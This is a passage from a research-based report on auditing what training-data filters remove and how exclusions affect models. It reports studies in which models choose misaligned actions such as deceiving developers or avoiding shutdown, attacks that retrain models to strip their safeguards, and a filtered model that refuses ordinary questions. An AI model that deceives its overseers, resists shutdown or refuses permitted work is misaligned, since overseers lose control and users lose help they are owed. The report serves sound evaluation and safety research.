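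In a second sample, of 80 training problems, the reviewers compared each problem with every benchmark question that had come up as a possible match, because a problem that differs from one question may still copy another and be rightly removed. Similarly, a web page wrongly flagged by one rule may be rightly flagged by another. At the loosest threshold the filter removed 59 of the 80 problems, and 52 of those removals, or 88 percent, were wrong. Xin points out that this is not the filter's overall error rate. The sample took up to five problems from each of 16 collections regardless of size, so small collections counted as much as large ones.

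### From a sample to an error rate

Suppose, as an illustration, that reviewers read 400 removed pages drawn at random and find 60 wrongly removed. The estimated error rate is 60/400, or 15 percent. The usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/400) ≈ 0.035,

where p is the estimated rate and n the number of pages read. The true rate therefore probably lies between 11.5 and 18.5 percent. If the filter removed 50 million pages, it wrongly removed somewhere between 5.8 and 9.3 million. The margin depends almost entirely on how many pages people read and hardly at all on how many the filter removed. To halve it, they must read four times as many. At two minutes a page, two reviewers would need about 27 hours of work between them for the 400.

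The formula assumes a simple random sample. If the auditor stratified, each part has to count according to its size. Suppose the removed set held nine million shop pages and one million health pages, and the auditor drew 200 of each. The reviewers find 10 of the shop pages and 50 of the health pages wrongly removed. That is again 60 of 400, but the error rate is now

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%,

give or take 2.8 points. An auditor who forgot the weights would report an error rate twice as high as the sample supports. One who reported only the 7 percent would hide the fact that a quarter of the removed health pages should have stayed, which is the number our clinic would want to see.

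Small samples are especially misleading when they contain no errors. Xin's best filter removed six of the 80 problems, and the reviewers confirmed no mistakes, though one case was left unresolved. Even a simple random sample of six with no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 39 percent. This kind of margin also doesn't account for mistakes by the reviewers, or for a purpose so vague that two careful people read it differently.

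### Why an accurate filter can remove mostly harmless pages

Many developers report a filter's recall, the share of harmful documents that it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it removes. In a hypothetical case, a filter with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate runs on a billion documents, of which 0.1 percent are harmful. It would remove 900,000 harmful documents and about 10 million harmless ones.

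| | Harmful documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Removed | 900,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Kept | 100,000 | 989,010,000 |

About 92 percent of the documents the filter removed are harmless. The filter also kept 99 percent of the harmless documents and cut the harmful share of the corpus from one in a thousand to about one in ten thousand. Someone whose page was removed will quote the first figure and the developer will quote the others, but neither is misleading anyone as long as all the figures are public.

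A filter's precision, the share of its removals that are correct, depends heavily on how common harmful documents are. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and found that between 2.1 and 4.1 percent were toxic, meaning that they promote harm. If 3 percent of a billion documents were harmful, a filter that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly removed 1 percent of the rest would remove 27 million harmful documents and 9.7 million harmless ones, so about one removal in four would be wrong. A developer can't expect precision measured on a test set to hold on the web, because test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful pages, which raises precision.

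### The C4 blocklist

The best-known audit of a removed set is *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), in which Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4's rule of removing any page that contained a word on a blocklist. C4's creators had released the code for building the corpus but not the pages it discarded, so the researchers hosted one version built with the blocklist and one without, and compared them. The blocklist came from a search engine whose developers had wanted to keep rude words out of its suggested searches.

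The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6 percent, but these contained 21 percent of the tokens. That works out to an average of about 1,400 tokens per removed page and 430 per surviving page. A rule that a single word can trigger is more likely to remove long documents because they have more chances to contain one.

Dodge and colleagues then used a classifier trained on tweets to assign each page its most likely dialect. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the pages assigned to African American English and 32 percent of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent for White-aligned English and 7.2 percent for the remaining category. Among identity terms, those for sexual orientations were most strongly associated with removal.

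These gaps in removal don't show how many pages were removed by mistake, and there is less evidence on that. The researchers sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual, and others concerned medicine, law or infant care. The other 69 percent weren't necessarily mistakes, since the list was also meant to catch hateful and obscene text. The researchers also read removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. If they read 50 pages for each word, as the percentages suggest, the margins of error are 11 to 13 points. So the rule removed many of these pages by mistake, though most of the removals matched its purpose.

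The dialect figures also depend on a classifier that often mislabels texts. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 texts that the same classifier had assigned to the dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts classified with 50 to 60 percent confidence, but in only 23 percent of those classified with at least 90 percent confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42 percent therefore describes a mix of documents, only some of them in African American English.

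The gap still seems to be real. A different program, which looks for grammatical features such as "he running" for "he is running", found that every feature was less common after the blocklist was applied. Deas and colleagues also tried 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep White mainstream English than the dialect. However, keeping more of the dialect's supposed examples would not necessarily serve its speakers. The readers thought that more than a quarter of the examples in C4 might be unsuitable for a model to produce, although they agreed little with one another on this.

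### What site owners say about themselves

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses websites' descriptions of their owners instead of guessing who people are from how they write. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to identify each site's subject, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and the owner's occupations and country, if mentioned. They then ran another randomly chosen page from each site through ten common filters for quality and English.

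One of the ten was a set of rules on length, repetition, symbols and common words that Google DeepMind's Gopher model made popular. It removed 47 percent of the pages from sites about women's fashion and 19 percent of those from legal sites. For the quality classifiers, the researchers looked at the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. If occupation made no difference, about 10 percent of each occupation's pages would fall there. Under a replica of GPT-3's classifier, 33 percent of home inspectors' pages did. As in the school-newspaper study, a page's subject affected its score more than most facts about its author did.

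The Gopher rules removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals', though the researchers had expected organisations to do better because they have editors and money. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores, although they had expected one.

Location mattered most for the language filters. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though every page in the study had already passed another English test. Some of the removed pages were in English but had many product and place names, which led the software to misidentify the language. Others had the same content in two languages. For example, a filter could remove an Osaka clinic's page from an English corpus because it gives the same advice in English and Japanese.

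Lucy and colleagues could assign a country to only 63 percent of the sites, with about 91 percent accuracy. They also didn't ask reviewers to judge whether each removal was right. For example, a fashion shop's page may consist of sizes and stock codes, which a developer who wants prose would want to remove. The study is strong evidence that filters sort by subject and place, but we can't calculate an error rate from it.

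### How small gaps grow

*AboutMe* tested its filters one at a time, whereas developers run them in sequence. If filters act independently, the shares they keep multiply. With a₁, a₂ and so on as the shares of group A that the successive filters remove, and b₁, b₂ and so on as those for group B,

A's survival relative to B's = (1 − a₁)/(1 − b₁) × (1 − a₂)/(1 − b₂) × …

The Gopher rules removed 31 percent of pages from Eastern Asia and 26 percent from Northern Europe. A modest difference like this grows when several filters are applied in sequence. Five independent filters with these same removal rates would keep 15.6 percent (0.69⁵) of the Eastern Asian pages and 22.2 percent (0.74⁵) of the Northern European ones. If both regions started with the same number of pages, the final corpus would have about 70 Eastern Asian pages for every 100 Northern European ones.

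Assuming that the filters act independently gives close to the worst case. If all five removed exactly the same pages, there would still be 93 Asian pages for every 100 European ones. Real filters overlap considerably, as the trials on Common Crawl text showed, so a real pipeline probably falls between these two cases. The pipeline in *FLUX* kept 8.84 percent of its tokens before deduplication, although many of its rules removed less than 0.2 percent each. To measure how far the gaps have grown, a developer should follow the sample drawn at the start through the pipeline and compare the groups again at the end.

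The web also has gaps before any filter runs. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studied these gaps in DataComp, a benchmark for building collections of captioned images. The researchers audited a filter that uses CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption fits its image, then keeps the top 30 percent. They ran it on 12.8 million image-caption pairs. Since the collection doesn't record who appears in the pictures, they had Amazon's face-analysis software guess the sex and age of people in a sample, which they limited to the about 11,000 images where it found exactly one face.

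The sample had 42.1 percent more images labelled male than female before filtering and 63.9 percent more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that a group that starts with fewer images also loses a larger share of them. Male images passed the filter about 1.15 times as often as female ones, which accounts for the size of the increase under the formula above (1.42 × 1.15 ≈ 1.64). A second filter with the same ratio would raise the surplus to 89 percent.

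When the researchers repeated the test with a different method of guessing sex, 608 of 2,444 images labeled female passed, compared with 847 of 3,070 labeled male. The gap is 2.7 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.3, so the direction of the finding is probably right but its size is uncertain. Among children, the pattern reversed, and images of girls passed more often than images of boys. The labels are software guesses, which are less accurate for some groups than for others. Caption keywords can also mislead. The researchers stopped using "white" and "black" when they noticed that the words mostly described clothes.

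Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words, much as in C4, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive text. English captions passed 48 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent overall, as expected for a model trained on English. The researchers acknowledge that websites showing some groups may have poorer captions. In that case the filter would be doing what its developers intended, and critics would have to object to its purpose.

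### Women, men and the choice of filter

An auditor of a commercial filter first has to find out what it is. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked for descriptions of harm filtering in 55 technical reports on English language models. The 2025 preprint of their study lists eight approaches, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, blocked addresses and selection by human reviewers. They found no description for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They also found that newer reports tended to include less information about filtering than those from a few years earlier. Google's report on its Gemma models, for instance, had only one short paragraph on it.

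The researchers could therefore test only filters they were able to rebuild. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl and found the names of people with entries in Wikidata, a public database. They then recorded how many mentions of these people each of seven filters removed. They use "post-colonial" to describe people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

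| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity scores) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity scores) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
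| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as the good examples | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as the good examples | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters worsen the underrepresentation of women. The results for the C4 word list and two of the toxicity classifiers clearly support this. The slur list supports it only weakly, and the difference for Perspective is too small to mean much. The quality classifiers instead removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women.

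When a developer uses both kinds of filter, the quality classifier has the larger effect because it removes much more. If the C4 word list and the Reddit-based classifier acted independently, the table implies that together they would raise women's share of all mentions from about 21 to 24 percent. A pipeline can therefore raise women's share even if one of its filters lowers it, but the word list would still remove some mentions of women by mistake.

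Not every mention that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed was removed by mistake. Among Western women, the occupation they removed most often was pornographic actor, as expected of filters that target sexual text. The benchmark covers only people well known enough to have a database entry, and it counts mentions of women rather than writing by women. A page that one developer's toxicity filter removes may pass another's, since profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

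### What two readers would have kept

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) compared four filters with three guardrails, programs that screen what users ask a finished model and what it answers. Two readers reviewed 500 sentences from Common Crawl and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged.

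The 88.5 percent figure can't be read as the filters' error rate, partly because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. That makes sense for studying disagreement, but it leaves fewer of the plain cases that every system flags and most people would remove. The readers also weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, rather than judging each filter against its stated purpose. They could therefore keep a sentence that a filter against sexual language had correctly identified as sexual.

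Both readers were linguistics students on an internship. They gave the same answer on 85 percent of the sentences, but because each would have kept most of them, they would have agreed on about 72 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46, usually considered moderate. Stranisci and colleagues call the exercise a first pass. It supports the claim that these two people disagreed with the filters most of the time, but the share of wrong removals on the web could be much lower.

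The study's group rates need similar care. The C4 word list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. But the researchers calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not mean that the list would remove three quarters of all sentences about transgender people. For Central America, the word list's rate was 99.3 percent and the slur list's was 0.2 percent, which means nearly every sentence about the region was in the set because the word list had flagged it. The researchers also calculated the margins of error as if each sentence were independent, although a few documents full of similar adverts could produce an extreme rate.

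### What filters miss

A developer could eliminate wrongful removals by turning the filter off, so an audit also has to count wrongly kept documents, which are harder to find. In the invented example of a billion documents, about one kept document in 10,000 is harmful, so a random sample of 400 would most likely contain none. The auditor has to search where misses are likely, such as just below the threshold or among kept pages that a second filter flags.

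To build a test set, Mendu and colleagues first gave a language model a deliberately broad prompt, which reduced a million random pages to about 50,000 that might involve some harm. From these and some unrelated pages they selected 491, which two experienced reviewers labelled. The labels separate toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, such as medical advice on eating disorders. Perspective API caught 51 percent of the toxic pages, and 80 percent of the pages it flagged were toxic. The researchers' own prompt caught 79 percent, and 87 percent of the pages it flagged were toxic. These figures exclude any toxic pages that the first, broad prompt missed, so the true recall may be lower.

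A quality filter is a poor substitute for a harm filter. In the Stranisci and Hardmeier benchmark, the Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85 percent of all sentences and at least 90 percent of those flagged by the harm filters. The Reddit-based classifier kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69 percent of the flagged ones. Both therefore raised the proportion of flagged text in the corpus. DataComp had a dedicated filter for sexual content, but among about 4,100 captions from adult or violent websites that had passed the filter, Hong and colleagues found 211 that were sexually explicit.

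A second filter makes mistakes too, so an auditor should check its flags before relying on them. In the June audit, one guardrail flagged as toxic or demeaning 2,948 sentences that all four filters had passed. Readers in the same study would have kept nine in ten of the guardrail-flagged sentences they saw, so it is unclear how many of the 2,948 the filters should have removed.

Xin's results on mathematics problems show that reporting only one kind of error can mislead. On collections set aside for testing, a filter that removed only exact copies of benchmark questions made no wrong removals, but it caught only 7 percent of the copies and near-copies among the possible matches. The loosest similarity filter caught 99 percent, but only 16 percent of its flags were correct. The filter that used a language model's judgments caught 98 percent, and 98 percent of its flags were correct. Across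 all 16 collections, it removed 1,314 problems, while the loosest similarity filter removed 16,067.

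## Testing how an exclusion changes the model

Reading what a filter removed can show that it wrongly excluded a million health pages, but not that the model answers health questions any worse as a result, because the model may have learned the same facts from pages that stayed. Testing for that effect requires an ablation, in which researchers train one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text. Published ablations have produced conflicting results about whether filtering helps. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the filter removed, how large the models were, and whether the researchers tested them before or after further training.

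### A fair comparison

The two models should have the same architecture (size and internal design) and train on the same number of tokens in the same order. Because the filtered corpus is smaller, a single pass through it would give the filtered model less training, and a low score could come from that shortage rather than from the missing documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, started a second pass through the filtered text and continued until the totals matched. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, filled the gaps with random repeats of documents that had passed the filter. They suspect that a reshuffled order explains some of the differences between their models' exam scores.

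Two models trained on identical text will score differently if training starts from different random weights. A developer therefore needs several training runs with the filter and several without.

In an invented example, a developer trains three models per arm. The filtered models score 1.2 points higher on average, and scores within an arm vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 95 percent interval for the true difference is

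1.2 ± t × s × √(2/n) = 1.2 ± 2.78 × 0.8 × √(2/3) ≈ 1.2 ± 1.8,

where s is the standard deviation and n the number of runs per arm. The multiplier t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because six runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The filter may have cost the model 0.6 points or gained it 3.0, so the experiment has not shown an effect. It has not shown the absence of one either.

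With five runs per arm and the same results, the margin would shrink to just under 1.2 points, barely small enough to show a gain. But planning on five runs is risky, because a real gain of 1.2 points would show up clearly in only about half of such experiments. Eight runs per arm would raise that share to about 80 percent.

Hardly anyone can afford to run this test on large models. Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100s. At $2 an hour, six runs would cost about $240,000, and the researchers trained each version only once. Their error bars come from asking the questions in eight formats, and many of O'Brien and colleagues' come from repeating attacks on the same model. Neither kind of error bar shows how much retraining the model would change the scores.

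### Toxic text

Removing toxic text from the training data makes a model produce less of it, but can also make the model harder to correct later. An early source for this is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023). As Rathi and Radford summarise it in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models trained on a smaller proportion of toxic text were less toxic, but also worse at recognising toxic text and harder to teach how to respond to it.

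*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes a similar result for models trained on different amounts of toxic text. The models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, the weights adjusted during training, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Models trained on toxic text produced more of it at first, but the researchers found their toxicity easier to reduce with several detoxification methods. Too much toxic text can again make a model harder to steer, and the researchers leave finding the best amount to future work.

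A developer who wants to know whether a toxicity filter works should therefore test the model after post-training as well as before it. Post-training turns a base model, which continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. A filter may seem to work when base models are compared and still leave the finished assistant no better, or even worse. O'Brien and colleagues saw signs of this when they attacked models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content. The filtered models did not consistently hold out longer than unfiltered ones against further training meant to undo their safeguards.

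### Hazardous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better against specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to release models that anyone could download and modify, but that knew little about biology relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from biology papers. It removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of training.

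The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public biology quiz that experts designed as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first repaired the quiz, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent. They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and made another version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times longer than models protected only in post-training.

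The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of knowledge and common sense, but the filter probably removed many harmless documents too. For the last 50 billion tokens, the researchers also tried a milder filter, which passed each document flagged by the keyword list to a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples. This filter removed 4.96 percent of documents, compared with 9.36 percent for the keyword list alone, so the classifier would have kept nearly half of what the keywords removed. A few broad tests could easily miss the loss of harmless documents such as a clinic's advice on infections.

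Rathi and Radford designed their filter to target pages like our clinic's, because they were using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They tried to remove medical text from the educational web corpus FineWeb-Edu while keeping biology, and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For some models, they removed whole medical documents. For others, they used a classifier to mark individual medical tokens, then either replaced those tokens with a placeholder or left them in the text without training the model to predict them.

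The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside medicine, except that the token-filtered model did slightly worse in biology. Replacing tokens was far more effective than removing documents. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. Both differences in computation grew with model size.

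The models did not decline to answer when they lacked knowledge. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed cancer among the conditions that dry lips may indicate. A developer who removes a subject from training must therefore also teach the model to decline questions about it. When Rathi and Radford tried this, the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and it did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

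Both experiments used proxies for danger and models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses. In their simulations, even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made the filter much less effective, so wrongly keeping a text is a bigger problem for this kind of filter than for a quality filter.

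### Text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether models behave worse after training on text about badly behaved AI. They used a list of terms about AI and sinister machines in fiction to remove 9.3 percent of the main training text. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the rest and compared it with O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, after putting that model through the same final phase of base training. For other models, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts well.

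The test presents 4,174 imagined situations, each with two possible actions, one of which is misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers generated the synthetic documents to match questions based on articles, and held back a second set of questions, based on textbooks, to see whether the effect would carry over. The table's post-training figures come from models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

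| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions: base model | After post-training | Misaligned choices, textbook questions: base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% | 40% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% | 22% | 23% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9% | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| Filtered, with good examples added | 4% | 7% | 4% | 6% |

After post-training, filtering alone reduced misaligned choices by 6 to 8 percentage points, while adding good examples reduced them by about 24 points. Filtering a corpus that already had the good examples changed the result by only 1 or 2 points, which could be chance, since there was only one run per version. On this evidence, a developer would improve behaviour more by adding text than by removing it.

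The researchers also trained a model on extra documents in which an AI behaves badly. Before post-training, it made misaligned choices on 51 percent of the article questions, more than the unfiltered model did. After post-training, it did so on 21 percent, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues point out that this resembles the result for toxic text.

A model's answer to a short two-option question may not predict what it would do with real tools and a long task. Random guessing would produce 50 percent misaligned choices, so the unfiltered base model's 45 percent is close to chance. On a personality questionnaire, the filtered base model's answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's. The researchers think the filtered model had seen too little text about AI to learn well how an AI system should behave.

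### Publishers who opted out

A developer who honours opt-outs cannot choose which subjects the training data loses. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of honouring them. They removed from FineWeb-Edu every site whose robots.txt file blocked any of a list of crawlers in January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8 percent. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full corpus and one from the permitted part.

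Over ten general benchmarks, the model trained on permitted text averaged 42.8 percent and the other model 42.5 percent. The small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The permitted-text model scored 57.5 percent on it and the other 52.2 percent, but there is no obvious reason why removing opted-out publishers would help with pronouns. Without WinoGrande, the permitted-text model would be 0.3 points behind. Any loss in performance from the exclusion is probably small, but with only one training run per model, the averages can't show which model is better.

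The researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, and the average barely changed. One reason is that other sites republish the same text. Documents sharing a passage of 50 consecutive tokens with a New York Times page made up 0.354 percent of the full corpus and 0.267 percent of the permitted part. For Medical Xpress, a health news site that itself republishes a lot, the shares were 0.702 and 0.637 percent. Because of this copying, the model loses little when a publisher opts out, but the publisher's words may stay in the corpus after the developer removes the publisher's site. A publisher who complains that its text is still there may be right even if the developer followed the publisher's robots.txt file exactly.

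Exclusions may do more harm to specialised knowledge. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without certain opted-out sites. Restoring nine large medical sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. The researchers regard this as a real difference and most others as noise. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because restoring news sites raised a score on changing facts by 1.3 points, nearly as much as the biomedical gain. In a shorter version of the experiment, restoring the medical sites didn't raise the biomedical score at all.

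If the gap is real, its cause is unclear. The medical sites contained about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for the news sites and 1.4 billion for the mathematics and science sites. Restoring the medical sites may have made a difference because medical publishers are hard to replace, or only because the researchers restored so much more medical text.

### "Low-quality" text

Developers who use quality filters often assume that poor text harms a model. Mohri and colleagues tested this by training models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, with and without widely used filters. They trained the models on the same sample many times over and compared the best result from each dataset. Their main measure was loss, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, averaged over three collections of web, educational and synthetic text.

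At 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions produced better models than the unfiltered text, even after 100 billion tokens of training. At 330 million parameters and above, the unfiltered text produced better models than all five if training went on long enough. Models of that size could even benefit from added pages whose words the researchers had randomly shuffled, presumably because a page that mentions both "France" and "Paris" is still informative when scrambled.

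The samples held between 670 million and 10 billion tokens, and the larger the sample, the more training a model needed on unfiltered text to beat one trained on the RefinedWeb selection. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest sample and ten through the largest. The researchers estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake the selection at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since the pool is 24,000 times larger than any they tested and the computation is about 2,000 times that of the largest training run they cite.

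The study also did not measure whether the models became more toxic, revealed private details or acquired dangerous knowledge, so it does not support dropping filters against those harms. It involved no post-training. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements that look like good text to do damage at any size, although they found few in a brief check of Common Crawl pages on four academic subjects.

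### Where the experiments conflict

FineWeb-Edu's quality filter improved its developers' test models, while Mohri and colleagues found that much smaller models eventually did better without filtering. These results are compatible because the experiments set different limits. The FineWeb-Edu models could train on only part of a much larger supply of text, so the filter helped to choose which part they used. Mohri and colleagues fixed the supply and let training continue, so a filter could only remove text. The first experiment is therefore more relevant to a developer with more text than computing power, and the second to one running out of text. The school and exam tests also favoured FineWeb-Edu's filter.

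In the experiments on both medicine and poor-quality text, larger models gained more from the text that the filter would have removed, so they lost more when it was filtered out. Rathi and Radford therefore found that their filter became more effective at suppressing medical knowledge as models grew, while Mohri and colleagues found that filters became less useful for improving models.

The conflict between the results for toxic text and hazardous knowledge is harder to resolve. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise facts, which a model learns from a small part of the corpus, but not a general tendency such as being abusive, which requires no special knowledge. Rathi and Radford's related explanation is that a model trained without medicine can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, whereas toxic messages mostly consist of ordinary words the model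 has seen elsewhere.

The results on text about AI fit this account only partly. Willingness to deceive is a tendency, yet filtering reduced misaligned choices, and some of the reduction lasted through post-training. The experiments also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested whether safeguards survive an attack, while Tice and colleagues mainly tested what a model chooses when nobody is attacking it. Researchers could learn more about this by removing toxic text, hazardous knowledge and text about AI from the same corpus, and giving every model the same post-training and tests, than by running another study of one category.

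### How excluded knowledge returns

Filtering controls what a model learns in training, but a model can also use documents supplied with a question. O'Brien and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked the questions once on their own and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, models trained on filtered data and models trained on unfiltered data both did well. Filtering had removed facts about a subject but not the general ability to find an answer in a passage.

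A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, stopped models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers trained the model further on biology papers and then supplied the abstract. The researchers add that someone who can find a dangerous document with a search tool could also read it without a model's help, so the extra danger may be limited.

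In one test, Fan and colleagues had a large model, DeepSeek-R1, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles and then answer them. It got 99.0 percent right with the article in its context and 91.7 percent without it. The second score suggests that the model had learned most of the facts in training or could work out the answer from the options. Fan and colleagues' own 1.5-billion-parameter models scored between 27 and 30 percent without the articles, where guessing would score 25 percent. So a strong model may need the document for only a few of the questions, while a weak one may need it for nearly all.

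A test of a training filter should therefore also cover the assistant with its search tool. The tester puts the same questions to the filtered and unfiltered models, with search off and then with search on. These invented results are for questions about contraception:

| Correct answers (illustration) | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with health pages | 80% | 91% |
| Model trained without them | 62% | 90% |

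The exclusion lowers the score by 18 points with search off and by one point with search on. The clinic's readers therefore lose little as long as the assistant actually searches and the retrieval index contains good health pages. If the same organisation also removed those pages from the index, most of the 18-point loss could return, even if each exclusion had seemed harmless when tested separately. If the subject had been dangerous, the same table would show that the training filter achieved almost nothing for an assistant with search.

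O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave sensitive material out of training and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. The company could then withdraw access without retraining the model. But because a model can retrieve pages it was not trained on, publishers and private individuals cannot keep a page's contents out of answers just by keeping the page out of training.

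### When retraining costs too much

The usual substitute for a full ablation is to train small models, called proxies, and assume that a large one would respond the same way. Mohri and colleagues' results show that this assumption can fail. A developer who tested filters only on the 15-million-parameter model would have chosen to filter, but testing on the billion-parameter model with long enough training would have led them not to.

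A proxy can also be too weak to show any effect. Rathi and Radford first tried their medical exams on models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters, but even the unfiltered ones did too badly for a useful comparison. If the filtered and unfiltered models are both guessing, their scores won't reveal any harm from the exclusion. For the smaller models, they measured loss on medical text instead, which can reveal differences long before a model can pass an exam.

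Training proxies of at least three sizes is safer because it shows whether the gap between the arms grows, shrinks or reverses as models get larger. A shrinking gap is poor evidence for a filter on a model a hundred times the size. If the gap is stable, the developer still needs to repeat the runs, which takes little compute with small models.

The other substitute is continued training, in which the developer trains one copy of an existing model a little longer with the disputed documents and another copy without them. This works well for testing whether adding a missing document would help, but it can't show the effect of removing documents the model has already learned from. Fan and colleagues could use it to test opted-out sites only because their starting model had never trained on those sites.

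Continued training can even show an effect in the wrong direction, because text may influence a model differently late in training. Tice and colleagues added their documents about badly behaved AI to one model throughout training and to another in a short extra phase at the end, using about a tenth as much text. On the article questions, the late addition raised misaligned choices in the base model from 45 to 74 percent, compared with 51 percent for the much larger amount spread throughout. After post-training, the model with the late addition chose misaligned actions 43 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model and 21 percent for the model trained on such text throughout. A developer who relied on continued training would have concluded that these documents make the finished assistant worse, although including them throughout training made it better.

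Someone who can't afford to train a model can still test existing ones. O'Brien et al. and Tice et al. have both published filtered and unfiltered versions of their models. A medical charity worried about keyword filters could ask both versions of O'Brien et al.'s models its own questions about infections and compare the answers. The results would apply only to those filters and to models of that size, but they might reveal a loss that the original benchmarks missed.

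## Writing a record of exclusions

Outsiders can use removal counts, error rates and ablation results only if the developer writes them down. Researchers and companies have proposed several standard forms for documenting datasets since 2018, so developers don't have to design their own. Most focus on the data that was kept, though some include more questions about removals than their reputation suggests.

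### What the existing standards ask

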